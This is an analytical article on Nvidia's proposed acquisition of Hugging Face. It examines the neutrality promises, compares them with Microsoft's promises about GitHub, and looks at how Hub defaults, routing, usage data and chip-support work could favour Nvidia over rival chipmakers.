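The US Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to act against deceptive business practices. In 2014, while Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, a senior commission official told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises to users after the sale. The commission could take a similar view of Nvidia's promises. But it would have to decide the case was worth bringing, and proving that a company has stopped "supporting" a chip is harder than proving that it has shared users' phone numbers.

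Businesses that pay Hugging Face have somewhat more leverage. A large customer that runs its models on AMD's chips could ask for a guarantee of continued support in its next contract. It could then sue if Hugging Face broke the guarantee, but only on its own behalf and only until the contract expired.

A regulator that approves a merger subject to a behavioural commitment can define what "support" means, set how long the commitment lasts, appoint someone to hear rivals' complaints and fine the company for violations. The Italian IT company noze notes in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* that authorities typically ask for interoperability and non-discriminatory access when a company buys a business at another stage of its supply chain. A non-discrimination requirement would require equal treatment, which Nvidia has not promised. Nvidia accepted conditions on its conduct in an earlier merger,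 but regulators have not yet decided what, if anything, to require for this deal.

Until they do, the promises depend mostly on the intentions and reputations of the people running Nvidia, and Huang, who made the promises, has resigned. Neither Nvidia's press release on his resignation nor the accompanying filing mentions Hugging Face, according to Inside the Suits.

His resignation doesn't cancel what Nvidia said as a company, but a new chief executive could drop the promises without going back on their own word. The board is still looking for a permanent successor, who may well arrive before the sale closes. Nvidia could reassure developers fairly easily by having that person repeat the promises, preferably with dates and a definition of "support".

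### The argument over neutrality

Before Nvidia confirmed the purchase, Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* argued that Hugging Face's brand rests on being neutral between hardware makers, and that ownership by the dominant GPU company would test this neutrality. After the announcement, Axios said it would be watching for signs that Nvidia was steering developers towards its own products.

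The main reply is that Nvidia would hurt itself by doing so. Monaghan, the Founder ETFs partner, told Axios that neutrality keeps developers on the site. He was comparing a Hub that works with any hardware to one that had become "an exclusively NVDA marketplace". He is surely right about that comparison, because if Nvidia shut out other chips, developers would notice within hours and many would start looking for another site.

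His argument is less convincing if Nvidia gives its own chips only a small advantage. A developer whose model runs 10% slower on an AMD chip can't easily tell whether the cause is AMD's hardware, AMD's software, or a Hugging Face engineer giving AMD support a lower priority. Few people would leave a site that holds 3 million models over a difference they couldn't explain. So Nvidia's self-interest probably protects developers mainly from obvious breaches, which Nvidia was least likely to commit anyway.

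Delangue answers that the same people will stay in charge. He aims to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (quoted in Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). This goes further than the announcement in which Huang promised openness but not independence.

There is no particular reason to doubt that he means it. He has argued for independent AI companies for years, and his staff know which decisions would upset developers. But he would be an Nvidia employee, and his boss could overrule or replace him. The retention programme gives people who care about neutrality a reason to stay, but it also makes resigning in protest expensive.

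Delangue's assurances also came in interviews and on social media, while the detailed written promises came from Nvidia. When noze published its article on September 3, Delangue had written on X of "our intention to join forces", but Hugging Face had posted nothing about the deal on its own blog.

Others close to the deal welcomed it for different reasons. In a social media post quoted in Fortune's *It’s official* (2026), Wolf called the company's history "a wild ride" and said the founders had never expected such a massive impact. Huang pointed to the infrastructure and engineering that Nvidia would bring. Those would help the Hub, but they don't bear on whether Nvidia would treat AMD fairly.

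noze has a more practical stake than most commentators because it builds private AI systems for customers from models on the Hub. It regards Nvidia's promises as precise enough to check, and suggests three things to watch in the code:

- Hugging Face's software fetches models from huggingface.co unless the user changes a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. That setting should keep working, so that users can fetch models from a copy of the Hub elsewhere.
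- The commands that the libraries send to the Hub should stay the same, because other companies' programs rely on them.
- Model cards should continue to accept instructions for running models on anyone's accelerators. The card for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, explains how to run it on Ascend, the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei.

Anyone can easily do these checks, and they would expose an attempt to lock users in or hide instructions for competing chips. To detect favouritism in what Hugging Face's engineers choose to work on, someone would also have to measure how soon and how well new models run on each company's hardware.

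noze also makes a useful distinction between a model's licence, the openness of its code and the neutrality of the site that distributes it. Alibaba can release a Qwen model under a licence that lets anybody do almost anything with it, and Nvidia can't change that licence by buying Hugging Face. Nvidia could still influence which version of the model people find and which chips it runs on most easily. Huang's many statements in favour of open models are therefore only indirect evidence that he would have run a neutral site.

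### What happened to Microsoft's promises about GitHub

Microsoft made very similar promises when it agreed to buy GitHub in June 2018. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, wrote that GitHub would operate independently and remain an open platform for all developers. He said developers would still be able to use the programming languages, tools and operating systems of their choice, and deploy their code to any cloud or device. Huang promises AI developers a similar list of choices.

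Many programmers distrusted Microsoft, which had spent years fighting open-source software. GitLab, a competing site, reported that people were moving code to it at ten times the usual rate. The European Commission nevertheless approved the purchase in October 2018 without conditions, so no European order ever held Microsoft to what it had said. The Commission reasoned that Microsoft had no incentive to undermine GitHub's openness, because developers could and would go elsewhere. Monaghan makes essentially the same argument.

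Microsoft kept its promise about choice, and most of those who left GitHub in 2018 had worried about things that didn't happen. Programmers can still use GitHub for code in any language and deploy that code to Amazon's or Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's Azure. GitHub made private repositories free for small groups in January 2019 and for teams of any size in 2020. By GitHub's own count, more than 180 million developers used it by late 2025.

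Microsoft did less well at keeping a more specific assurance. GitHub made Atom, a free code editor that competed with Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. In June 2018, Nat Friedman, the Microsoft executive chosen to run GitHub, told users on Reddit that the company would continue to develop both. GitHub retired Atom in December 2022. By then far more people used Microsoft's editor, so an independent GitHub might have made the same decision. But Atom's users had no way to hold Friedman to what he had said.

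The biggest dispute after Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 was over something its promises hadn't covered. In 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. It used an OpenAI model trained on public code, including code from GitHub. Some programmers objected that nobody had asked them, and a group of them sued in 2022, though a judge had dismissed most of their claims by mid-2024. In 2018 hardly anyone had thought to ask Microsoft what it would do with the contents of public repositories. Hugging Face's users may be making a similar mistake by concentrating on chips, since Huang has made no promise about what Nvidia could do with data on their searches and downloads.

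Copilot also shows how an owner can favour its own products while leaving users free to choose. Developers could still use the tools they wanted, as Nadella had promised, but Copilot was first available as an add-on for Microsoft's own editor, Visual Studio Code. Versions for some competing editors came about four months later.

GitHub remained formally independent for nearly seven years, although its chief executive reported to a senior Microsoft executive from the start. In August 2025 Thomas Dohmke, who had succeeded Friedman as chief executive, announced that he was leaving. Microsoft didn't replace him and placed GitHub's leadership within CoreAI, its division for AI tools. Two months later, news reports said that GitHub planned to move its own systems to Azure within two years. Neither change stopped anyone from using a rival cloud, but by then it was hard to say that GitHub operated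 independently.

The comparison with GitHub is encouraging in one respect, because Nvidia has many of the same good commercial reasons to keep its site open that Microsoft had. Both sites are mostly free and depend on what users upload, and both buyers could earn more from the site's growth than from its subscriptions.

However, Nvidia is in a much stronger position in its market than Microsoft was in 2018. Azure was then well behind Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft needed to win over developers who used other companies' products. Nvidia already leads in AI chips and has more to lose if the Hub helps people switch to AMD or Google. But most of the Hub's users already run their models on Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia may see little need to push them toward its chips.

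Staying neutral also takes more work at Hugging Face than at GitHub. GitHub can store a program regardless of where it will run, so Microsoft could keep its promise about clouds largely by leaving GitHub as it was. But a new AI model often needs extra code before it runs well on a particular accelerator. Hugging Face's staff write some of that code and have to review what the chipmakers contribute. Nvidia could therefore weaken support for its competitors without banning anything, by assigning too few people to this work.

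GitHub's history also suggests that one year after closing would be too early to judge whether Nvidia has kept its promises. In October 2019, a year after the sale to Microsoft closed, GitHub had its own chief executive, was still developing Atom and had just become cheaper. The changes that weakened Microsoft's promises came three to seven years after the sale. On the same timetable, any similar changes at Hugging Face would come between 2030 and 2034.

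## How an owner could steer users of the Hub

Nvidia could change what developers use without taking away any of their options, because Hugging Face already makes many small choices for people who don't make their own. Suppose a developer at a hotel chain wants a model to answer guests' emails. She opens the Hub's list of models, picks gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tries it on its page and copies the sample code into her program. A few months later she has enough traffic to rent a dedicated machine through Hugging Face. On the way she meets six defaults:

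| What she does | What happens if she changes nothing | What she could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the list of models | The "trending" ones come first | Sort by downloads, likes or date |
| Tries the model on its page | The page favours the provider with the most requests in the past week | Set her own order of providers |
| Runs the sample code | The fastest provider answers | Ask for the cheapest, or name one |
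| Pays | Hugging Face bills her, after a small free credit | Use her own account with a provider |
| Rents a dedicated machine | Hugging Face suggests the hardware | Pick other hardware from the menu |
| Loads the weights | The machine fetches them from huggingface.co | Point it to a copy elsewhere |

All six are compatible with Huang's promise that developers can use the hardware and infrastructure that "best fit their work", and Nvidia could change every one without breaking that promise.

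### Search order, trending lists and featured models

Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish the formula for its trending list. When a user asked about it on the company's forum, in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only person who replied guessed that it was "probably not publicized". Staff also pick some applications to feature.

If the sale closes, Nvidia will be ranking its own work, since by its own count it has more than 1,000 repositories on the Hub. It could favour Nemotron without naming it by giving extra weight to models that several inference providers offer, or that respond quickly on common hardware, and defend either change as helpful to users. Hugging Face's *Hub Integration* also describes a search filter that shows only models an inference provider already runs. Switching that filter on by default would hide nearly all of the Hub's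 3 million models from casual visitors.

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) examined how rankings affect choices on the travel site Expedia, using data from when the site showed some visitors hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had clicked, it didn't make them more likely to book. Developers may well behave similarly, using the trending list to choose which models to test and the test results to choose which one to keep. If so, they could still miss a good model because it ranked too low for them to test.

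Platform owners sometimes favour their own products. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record the Amazon search results of recruited shoppers. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products from other sellers. This advantage was 30% to 60% of the advantage sellers got by paying for a sponsored place.

Outsiders could run the same kind of study on the Hub, and more easily. According to a reply in the forum thread *Search "Trending" models in HfApi*, any program can read the trending list from a public address. Someone could save it every day and check whether Nvidia's models rank above others with similar numbers of recent likes and downloads. That would expose a large boost, but a small one would be harder to tell from an ordinary change to the ranking formula, especially if outsiders still didn't know it.

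### Leaderboards and evaluations

From 2023 until March 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which it tested more than 13,000 open-weight models on its own machines. It now mostly hosts leaderboards that other people run and displays scores that model makers and users submit. So it has less control over the results than before, but it can still choose which tests to display and which leaderboards to promote.

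Nvidia could use that choice to favor its own models even if every score were accurate. If every model page opened with results from RULER, the Nvidia test on which Nemotron 3 Super narrowly beat a Qwen model, Nemotron would look better. A speed leaderboard could have the same effect if it measured all models on one Nvidia GPU.

The rules of a leaderboard can also favour some entrants, even if nobody falsifies a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, which let the company pick a strong one to publish. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. The site's operators disputed some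 of the analysis.

A false score for an open-weight model would be fairly easy to expose, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test. Biased selection of tests is harder to prove. An outsider would have to compare the results of Nvidia's models on the tests the Hub displays with their results on a much wider set, and people would disagree about which tests belong in that set.

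### Deployment buttons and default hardware

A model's page has one menu of services that will run the model and another of commands for loading it into particular programs. When the inference provider Baseten joined in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) presented access from the Hub's model pages as one of the main benefits.

The evidence closest to the Hub's business suggests that such convenience matters a great deal. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines applications built on models without the usual refusals and traces which models their developers chose. Hartford's Dolphin models power 499 of the applications identified, or 30%. The paper attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in the model list of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging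 Face. However, Hartford has published 1,566 repositories, and this output may explain part of Dolphin's lead. Developers of mainstream applications may also choose models more carefully.

Nvidia would have the clearest interest in steering users' choice of hardware. When a customer sets up a dedicated machine through Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face suggests one that can run the chosen model. Several chips can often run the same model, and Nvidia could make its own the default whenever the others aren't clearly better. The customer would still see the alternatives in the menu.

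Nvidia could also steer users by giving them more free computing. Hugging Face's ZeroGPU service already lets developers run their Spaces on shared Nvidia GPUs for free. If Nvidia doubled the free allowance, AMD would have to offer free time on its own chips to compete, and it would struggle to object to a change that benefits users. Hugging Face has also given Nvidia special placement before. In March 2024, it added an option to some model pages that let organisations with a paid plan train on Nvidia's DGX Cloud.

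To detect bias in the hardware suggestions, someone could open the setup form for the same hundred models every month and record which machine it selects. They would then have to run the models on that machine and on the alternatives, and compare the cost per token. This is more work than saving a trending list, but a rival chipmaker could easily do it.

A growing share of the users who encounter these defaults are programs. Hugging Face publishes setup instructions for coding agents, and an agent that follows them may finish the job before its user sees any menu. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of agent traffic on the Hub in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Agents could make steering easier if they follow the instructions, or harder if their users ask them to compare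 prices, which they can do across a dozen providers in seconds.

### Routing among inference providers

Hugging Face's most explicit selection rule determines which company runs a model when a developer sends a request. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 services, including one of the company's own, and states that a request goes by default to the fastest one available for that model, measured in tokens per second. A developer can add ":cheapest" to the model's name to get the lowest price per output token, or ":preferred" to use their own ranking.

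Hugging Face has already changed this default once. In an earlier version of its *Inference Providers documentation*, the default was the first available provider in the user's order of preference. The change moved requests towards the fastest providers without removing any of the users' options.

Today's rule is probably not the one Nvidia would choose. Cerebras and Groq, which are both on the list, run models on chips of their own design that usually generate text much faster than GPUs. They should therefore win many of the requests for models they offer. If Nvidia changed the default from fastest to cheapest, a good share of those requests would probably move to companies that rent or own Nvidia GPUs. Most customers would get a smaller bill, and Nvidia could truthfully call the change an improvement. (Its own incentives have become more mixed since it licensed Groq's technology, because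 it now sells accelerators for fast inference too.)

Defaults have the most effect on people who don't care much about the choice. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with American desktop users, most of whom used Google. Requiring them to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers switched people's default to Bing, many didn't switch back. A developer who has picked gpt-oss-120b is unlikely to accept another model in its place, but she may never ask which of several companies is running it.

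A different rule applies when someone tries a model on its page. According to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*, the page prioritises providers by the number of requests Hugging Face has routed to them over the previous seven days, unless the user has set another order. The top provider gets more trial requests, which presumably count towards the next week's total, so a short promotion could keep a provider near the top long after the promotion ended.

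According to the same guide, Hugging Face controls which providers get onto the list. A provider has to contribute code, pay for a Team or Enterprise plan and wait for Hugging Face to enable its account. Automatic tests then run every six hours, and a chat model must start answering within five seconds. If a provider fails, Hugging Face removes it from the active list and retests it every hour. Nvidia could tighten a test that its own software passes easily, or answer some applicants more slowly than others.

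An owner has less room to steer people through fees, at least under the current rules. In *Pricing and Billing*, Hugging Face promises to pass on each provider's price with no markup. Free accounts get $0.10 of credit a month, enough for 200,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, and paying users get $2. The credit covers only requests that Hugging Face bills and that go to "eligible providers". An owner could narrow that category, or offer ten times the credit to people who use a provider it has invested in. Nvidia has a stake in at least one listed provider, Together AI.

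Routing is also the easiest part of the Hub to audit. Hugging Face publishes the available figures for each provider's price, delay and speed in machine-readable form, and another public address lists the models each provider runs. A researcher could send the same request every hour from several accounts, record which provider answers, and compare the records with the routing rule. The researcher could also time the answers in case the published speeds are wrong.

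One user has already done a small version of this, reporting in the forum thread *Hugging face inference providers, inference through :cheapest variant does not work correctly* that a ":cheapest" request had not gone to the provider with the lowest price. A reply suggested that the rule considers only providers available at that moment. A tester could tell an outage from favouritism with several thousand results, but not with one.

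Such an audit would only catch Nvidia breaking its own rule. If Nvidia openly replaced the rule with one that happened to suit it, the argument would be about its motive.

### Storage, download speed and prices

Hugging Face also decides how much people can store, how fast they can download and what they pay for both. Its documentation for organisations describes a graph that compares each month's downloads with the plan's allowance. Nvidia could keep the allowance but stop counting downloads to its partners' data centres.

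Faster downloads can save companies money when models are large. At 16 bits each, the weights of Tencent's Hy3 take up about 598 gigabytes. Downloading them would take 8 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or 80 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. If a cluster of eight Nvidia H100s costs $80 an hour and sits idle during the download, the wait costs about $11 at the faster speed and $106 at the slower one. A company that starts new machines every day would soon prefer the cloud with the faster connection.

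Some clouds may already have an advantage of this kind for ordinary technical reasons. In November 2025 Hugging Face announced that it would keep copies of models and datasets inside Google's cloud to speed up downloads there. Nvidia could make similar arrangements with the smaller clouds that buy its GPUs, and be slower to renew the one with its rival Google. Anybody can time downloads from different clouds, but a difference may be due to a better cable, a nearby copy or a deliberate decision. The terms of the agreements would help identify the cause, but companies don't usually publish them.

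### Usage data

Hugging Face's analytics products indicate how much more the Hub's owner can see than anyone else. In *Publisher Analytics*, Hugging Face offers paying organisations daily download figures, but only for their own repositories. Enterprise Plus customers can pay extra for logs that list the time, country and software used for each request, with a scrambled code in place of the user's identity. Hugging Face's servers handle these requests for all publishers, so Nvidia could in principle have similar records for the whole Hub, without the scrambling.

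The public counts are crude by comparison, and AI World points out that people can inflate a model's popularity by downloading it repeatedly. Hugging Face can do better because it sees the internet address each request comes from, which often identifies a company's network. *Datasets Download Stats* explains that, for datasets, Hugging Face counts everything one address downloads within five minutes as a single download.

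AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new models on the Hub in 2026, more than any other American company, according to The AI Wire. AMD could pay for logs about its own models, while Nvidia would have access to the logs for both companies' models. The line of text identifying the program could be especially useful, because PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, comes in separate versions for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If that line includes the version's full name, Nvidia could tell which chips a company is trying out.

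Inference providers would expose even more. Requests to them pass through Hugging Face's servers, even when customers use their own accounts with a provider. For requests billed through Hugging Face, it asks each provider for the exact cost, in billionths of a dollar, as often as once a minute. The owner could work out how much each provider earns through the Hub, and from which models, without reading any prompts. Many of these providers buy or rent Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia could learn how badly a provider needs more of them before negotiating the price.

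The research firm Gartner assumes that Nvidia will use such information. In *NVIDIA's Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026), it advises clients to plan "for your pull data", the records of what they download, "to be NVIDIA's asset". Privacy law and customers' contracts would limit what Nvidia could do with records about identifiable people. They would place much less restriction on its use of totals, which could show a sudden rise in downloads of models for a competitor's chip.

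Outsiders have almost no way to detect whether Nvidia's salespeople use the Hub's logs, because checking would require access to Nvidia's internal systems. Trending lists and routing decisions have effects that outsiders can measure, but a well-timed sales call looks the same whether or not the salesperson has seen the logs.

### How concentrated downloads are

Downloads on the Hub are concentrated in a small share of models, so an owner might seem able to move the whole market by changing a few prominent places on the site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful measurement, based on Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The 2,875 models that ranked among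 the 200 most popular in at least one of 265 weeks received 49.6% of all downloads.

Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models, apparently because the company confused the weekly lists with the total. Concentration in that period was therefore lower than reported, though still high.

Other counts use the public figures. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman analysed the 3,000 most-downloaded models on July 9, 2026. The top ten accounted for 24.8% of the downloads in that group and the top 100 for 53.4%. The 50 most-downloaded publishers account for 80.22% of downloads from the whole Hub, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*.

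Downloads also became less concentrated as Google, Meta and OpenAI lost the 40% to 60% share they had once held between them, then more concentrated again in 2025 with the success of Qwen and DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues measured this partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1 and two equal companies score 0.5.

But most downloads don't come from people browsing the site. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, which theCUBE Research also reports, only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps programs search text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and only 5,156 likes. None of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Programs fetch these models because somebody wrote their names into the code years ago, so a new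 trending list won't affect those downloads.

So an owner would mainly influence new projects. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models less than a year old, the leading publisher was the account that repackages models for LM Studio, a program for running them on personal computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, ahead of AI laboratories such as DeepSeek, which had 9.6%. LM Studio recommends that account's versions to its users. The figures can't prove that the recommendation caused the downloads, but they fit what happened with Dolphin and Ollama.

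An outsider checking whether Nvidia was steering users should therefore study new models and ignore the Hub's overall totals. But the Hub's owner would still control how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, but a year later Hugging Face's figures implied only about 426,000, although the Hub had grown by more than a million models. Hugging Face probably changed how it counts. A user who tracked the supposedly cumulative totals reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that some had fallen, and asked why. There is no sign that Hugging Face changed the figures to favour anyone, but independent researchers would need to keep their own copies of the data.

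### Whether users would notice and leave

The usual reply, which Monaghan also made, is that steering users would damage Nvidia's own property. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications, makes the same argument about favouring some model makers over others, but adds that companies have quietly abandoned such commitments before.

Experience with larger platforms suggests that bias would not drive many users away. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had put its own shopping service at the top of search results and pushed competing services down. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on page four on average. Google kept more than 90% of searches in most European countries. Amazon's shoppers have not left over its treatment of its own brands either. People put up with some bias when a site is otherwise useful, and most never notice it.

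However, the Hub's users are harder to fool than shoppers. Many of them can write a program to check a ranking, and companies such as AMD and Cerebras would have good reason to pay for one. Nvidia would also gain too little from steering requests to justify a scandal. Hugging Face's whole revenue is tiny by Nvidia's standards, so redirecting a fraction of its requests would bring in almost nothing.

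Making Nvidia's GPUs the default hardware is more tempting, because a company that builds its first product on them may keep buying them for years. Using the Hub's usage data is more tempting still, because it could help Nvidia win customers from AMD without making the Hub any worse. Users couldn't see this happening, so they would have no reason to leave over it.

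## Effects on rival chipmakers and cloud companies

A new AI model runs well on a chip only if someone has written code for that kind of chip and keeps it working. Hugging Face's engineers write some of this code, so if the sale closes, Nvidia's rivals will depend on Nvidia's employees for some of the software for their own chips.

### How a model comes to run on a chip

When a language model produces text, the chip does a long series of calculations, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Each kind of calculation needs a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. The transformers library mostly relies on kernels written by others. It describes a model as a sequence of steps in PyTorch, which finds a kernel for each step that works on the machine's chip.

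Most new models reuse familiar steps, so they run on any chip that PyTorch supports. But when a laboratory invents a new step or stores its weights in an unusual number format, a particular chip may lack the kernel it needs. Until someone writes that kernel, the program either stops with an error or uses a workaround that can be very slow, such as running the step on the computer's CPU.

Nvidia's main advantage over rival chipmakers is CUDA, which it released in 2007. Most AI researchers have Nvidia GPUs, so they tend to write new kernels in CUDA first and add support for other chips later. ABI Research describes CUDA as a "protective moat" that keeps developers on Nvidia's hardware. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, includes a programming language, HIP, that is similar enough to CUDA that much CUDA code can be converted almost automatically. But a kernel tuned for one chip's memory seldom reaches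 full speed on another. In GIXtools' *AMD acquires Brium to loosen Nvidia’s grip on AI software*, Manish Rawat of the research firm TechInsights says that matching Nvidia's performance on AMD's GPUs takes deep expertise in AMD's hardware, and that many tools don't support AMD at all.

Speed matters because customers pay for chips by the hour. Suppose an AMD GPU rents for 20% less than a comparable Nvidia one. It costs less per token only if it produces more than 80% as many tokens per hour. If a poor kernel limits it to half the Nvidia chip's speed, each token costs 60% more, and AMD loses the customer even though the model runs correctly.

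### Who writes the code

The work is divided differently for each kind of chip:

| Hardware | Support in transformers or its add-ons | Support in llama.cpp | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD GPUs | PyTorch with ROCm | HIP, Vulkan | AMD, Hugging Face, llama.cpp contributors |
| Intel GPUs and Gaudi | PyTorch, Optimum packages | SYCL, Vulkan (GPUs only) | Intel, Hugging Face |
| Google TPU | Optimum package | None | Google, Hugging Face |
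| Amazon Trainium | Optimum package | None | Amazon, Hugging Face |
| Qualcomm phone and laptop chips | None in Optimum | OpenCL, Hexagon | Qualcomm |
| Apple chips | PyTorch | Metal | Apple for PyTorch, Gerganov for llama.cpp |

Optimum is a family of add-on packages that tune Hugging Face's transformers library for particular chips. The *Optimum documentation* lists Amazon, Google, Intel, Nvidia and the Korean startup FuriosaAI among its hardware partners, but not AMD. When Hugging Face announced its partnership with AMD in 2023, it expected to produce an Optimum library for AMD's chips, and *optimum 2.1.0* does include an AMD option. AMD has probably lost little by its absence from the newer list, because Hugging Face now tests the transformers library itself on AMD's GPUs.

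Hugging Face tests AMD's chips quite thoroughly. In July 2026, it published its first results for AMD's new MI455X accelerator on 24 important model designs (Hugging Face, 2026). After some fixes, about 99.5% of the tests passed. In the library's daily testing, the pass rate was 99.4% on AMD's older MI300 and 99.1% on Nvidia's A10. These figures mainly measure whether the software works correctly, and Hugging Face had not yet compared speeds. AMD's chips don't appear neglected, but the results don't show that AMD has overtaken Nvidia's software, partly because the A10 is a fairly old and modest card.

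AMD needs this software to sell its hardware's main attraction, memory, because customers benefit from the extra memory only if their models run properly. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, compared with 192 for the MI300. Hugging Face loaded a 64-gigabyte Qwen model on each, leaving 368 and 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results stored for each conversation. The MI455X could handle more than three times as many requests at once.

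The standard tools in Hugging Face's transformers library detect Intel's Gaudi accelerators and use them without further changes to the program, according to *Intel Gaudi*, a page of the library's documentation. Amazon's Trainium takes more preparation, because users have to compile a model (translate it for the chip) before they run it. Hugging Face saves them time by storing compiled versions of popular models on the Hub. If Hugging Face became slow to add new ones, Trainium would look less convenient even if the Optimum package hadn't changed.

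Much of the work on llama.cpp comes from outside Hugging Face. The project's *CODEOWNERS* file, which lists people who have volunteered to review changes, gives a rough idea of who looked after each part in February 2026, around the time the team joined Hugging Face. It lists two Qualcomm engineers for the Qualcomm code, Gerganov for Apple's, a contributor called IMbackK for AMD's, and three reviewers for the code for IBM's mainframe processors. It lists nobody for SYCL, the code for Intel's GPUs, although people can review changes without being listed. The code for Nvidia's GPUs also supports AMD's through HIP, according to the llama.cpp README, so an improvement for one can help the other.

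### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models came out on August 5, 2025. They stored most of their weights in MXFP4, a compact four-bit format that few models had used, and they needed several new kernels. Gerganov's team added support to llama.cpp the same day, but not for every chip:

| Chip | Code | gpt-oss support in its original format |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA | August 5 |
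| AMD GPUs | HIP or Vulkan | August 5 |
| Apple chips | Metal | August 5 |
| Intel GPUs | Vulkan | August 5 |
| Qualcomm GPUs | OpenCL | August 15 |
| Intel GPUs | SYCL | December |

Intel appears twice because its customers could run gpt-oss through either Vulkan or SYCL. Vulkan is a general graphics standard that works on most companies' GPUs, while SYCL is the route Intel's engineers built for its own hardware. In September, SYCL users could still run gpt-oss, but llama.cpp would move the unsupported steps to the CPU. Intel's GPUs were therefore formally supported throughout, but customers who had chosen Intel's preferred software waited four months for it to run the model properly.

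Some of the code still needed work after the early dates. The llama.cpp change log for August 19 and 20 includes a fix to the OpenCL code by one of the Qualcomm engineers and another signed by an employee of the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads. Chipmakers' staff often do this follow-up work, and a company that assigns fewer people to it usually falls behind.

Nvidia had an advantage before it owned any of the software. The llama.cpp README describes the project's gpt-oss support as a collaboration with Nvidia, and chipmakers get tuned code on the first day by working with the developers before release. But AMD and Apple were ready that day too. Nvidia's ownership can't have caused the longest delay, since Nvidia owned neither llama.cpp nor Hugging Face at the time. Staffing at Intel is a more likely cause.

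That makes future delays harder to interpret. If support for an Intel or AMD chip came four months late in 2028, critics would suspect Nvidia, and Nvidia could point out that such delays also happened in 2025. By the time anyone established the cause, many customers would have chosen their hardware or moved on to a newer model.

### How support could slow down

Hartford, the creator of Dolphin, considers this the main danger of the deal. He told Forlini that transformers is "the gatekeeper for model releases". He thinks Hugging Face has so far had only a natural bias towards Nvidia, because most users own Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's ownership would give it an incentive to disfavour competitors. He said "the dynamics of ownership" would be enough to cause this without any conspiracy.

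A manager could slow support for rival chips through ordinary decisions about staff time. If five people work on Nvidia's chips and one works on all other chips, AMD's code will wait longer, even if that person is fair. Tests also need physical machines, which somebody has to buy or lend and then maintain. In September 2025, Gerganov switched off llama.cpp's automatic tests on AMD machines in the same change that updated the Nvidia ones. The llama.cpp change log gives no reason, and the gap may have been short, but faults on AMD's chips are easier to miss while such tests are off.

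Peddie (2026) argues in *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $13B* that Nvidia could gain an advantage without slowing its rivals down. It could make its own route so good that a developer finds a model, tunes it for an Nvidia GPU and deploys it with Nvidia's software in a few easy steps. Support for AMD could then fall behind even if it stayed as good as it is today.

Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, said on the September 3 press call that expanding the developer community depends on trust and on letting people run models anywhere, so Nvidia is "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral". Like Monaghan's argument, this is more reassuring about whether Nvidia will exclude rivals outright than about whether it will be slow to support them.

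Gerganov made a more specific commitment for llama.cpp, writing after the announcement that the project would stay hardware-agnostic and that work on the code for every kind of chip would continue as usual, shaped by the community. He also said that Nvidia's engineers had contributed for more than a year and that the company had supplied machines for development and testing. Some of that work helps competitors, since Jeff Bolz of Nvidia is one of the main contributors to the Vulkan code, which also runs on AMD's and Intel's GPUs.

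Even if Nvidia behaves well, the acquisition could also delay Hugging Face's support for AMD's next accelerator by months. AMD gave Hugging Face early access to the MI455X, and the two companies used the time to fix faults and have results ready when AMD introduced the chip. After the sale, AMD would be lending its unreleased hardware to employees of its largest competitor. It could ask for a separate team that shares nothing with the rest of Nvidia, but its lawyers may well prefer to wait until the chip is public.

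### AMD, Intel and Qualcomm

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all shareholders and partners of Hugging Face. The sale would end their shareholdings and complicate their partnerships. None of the three seems to have publicly opposed the deal.

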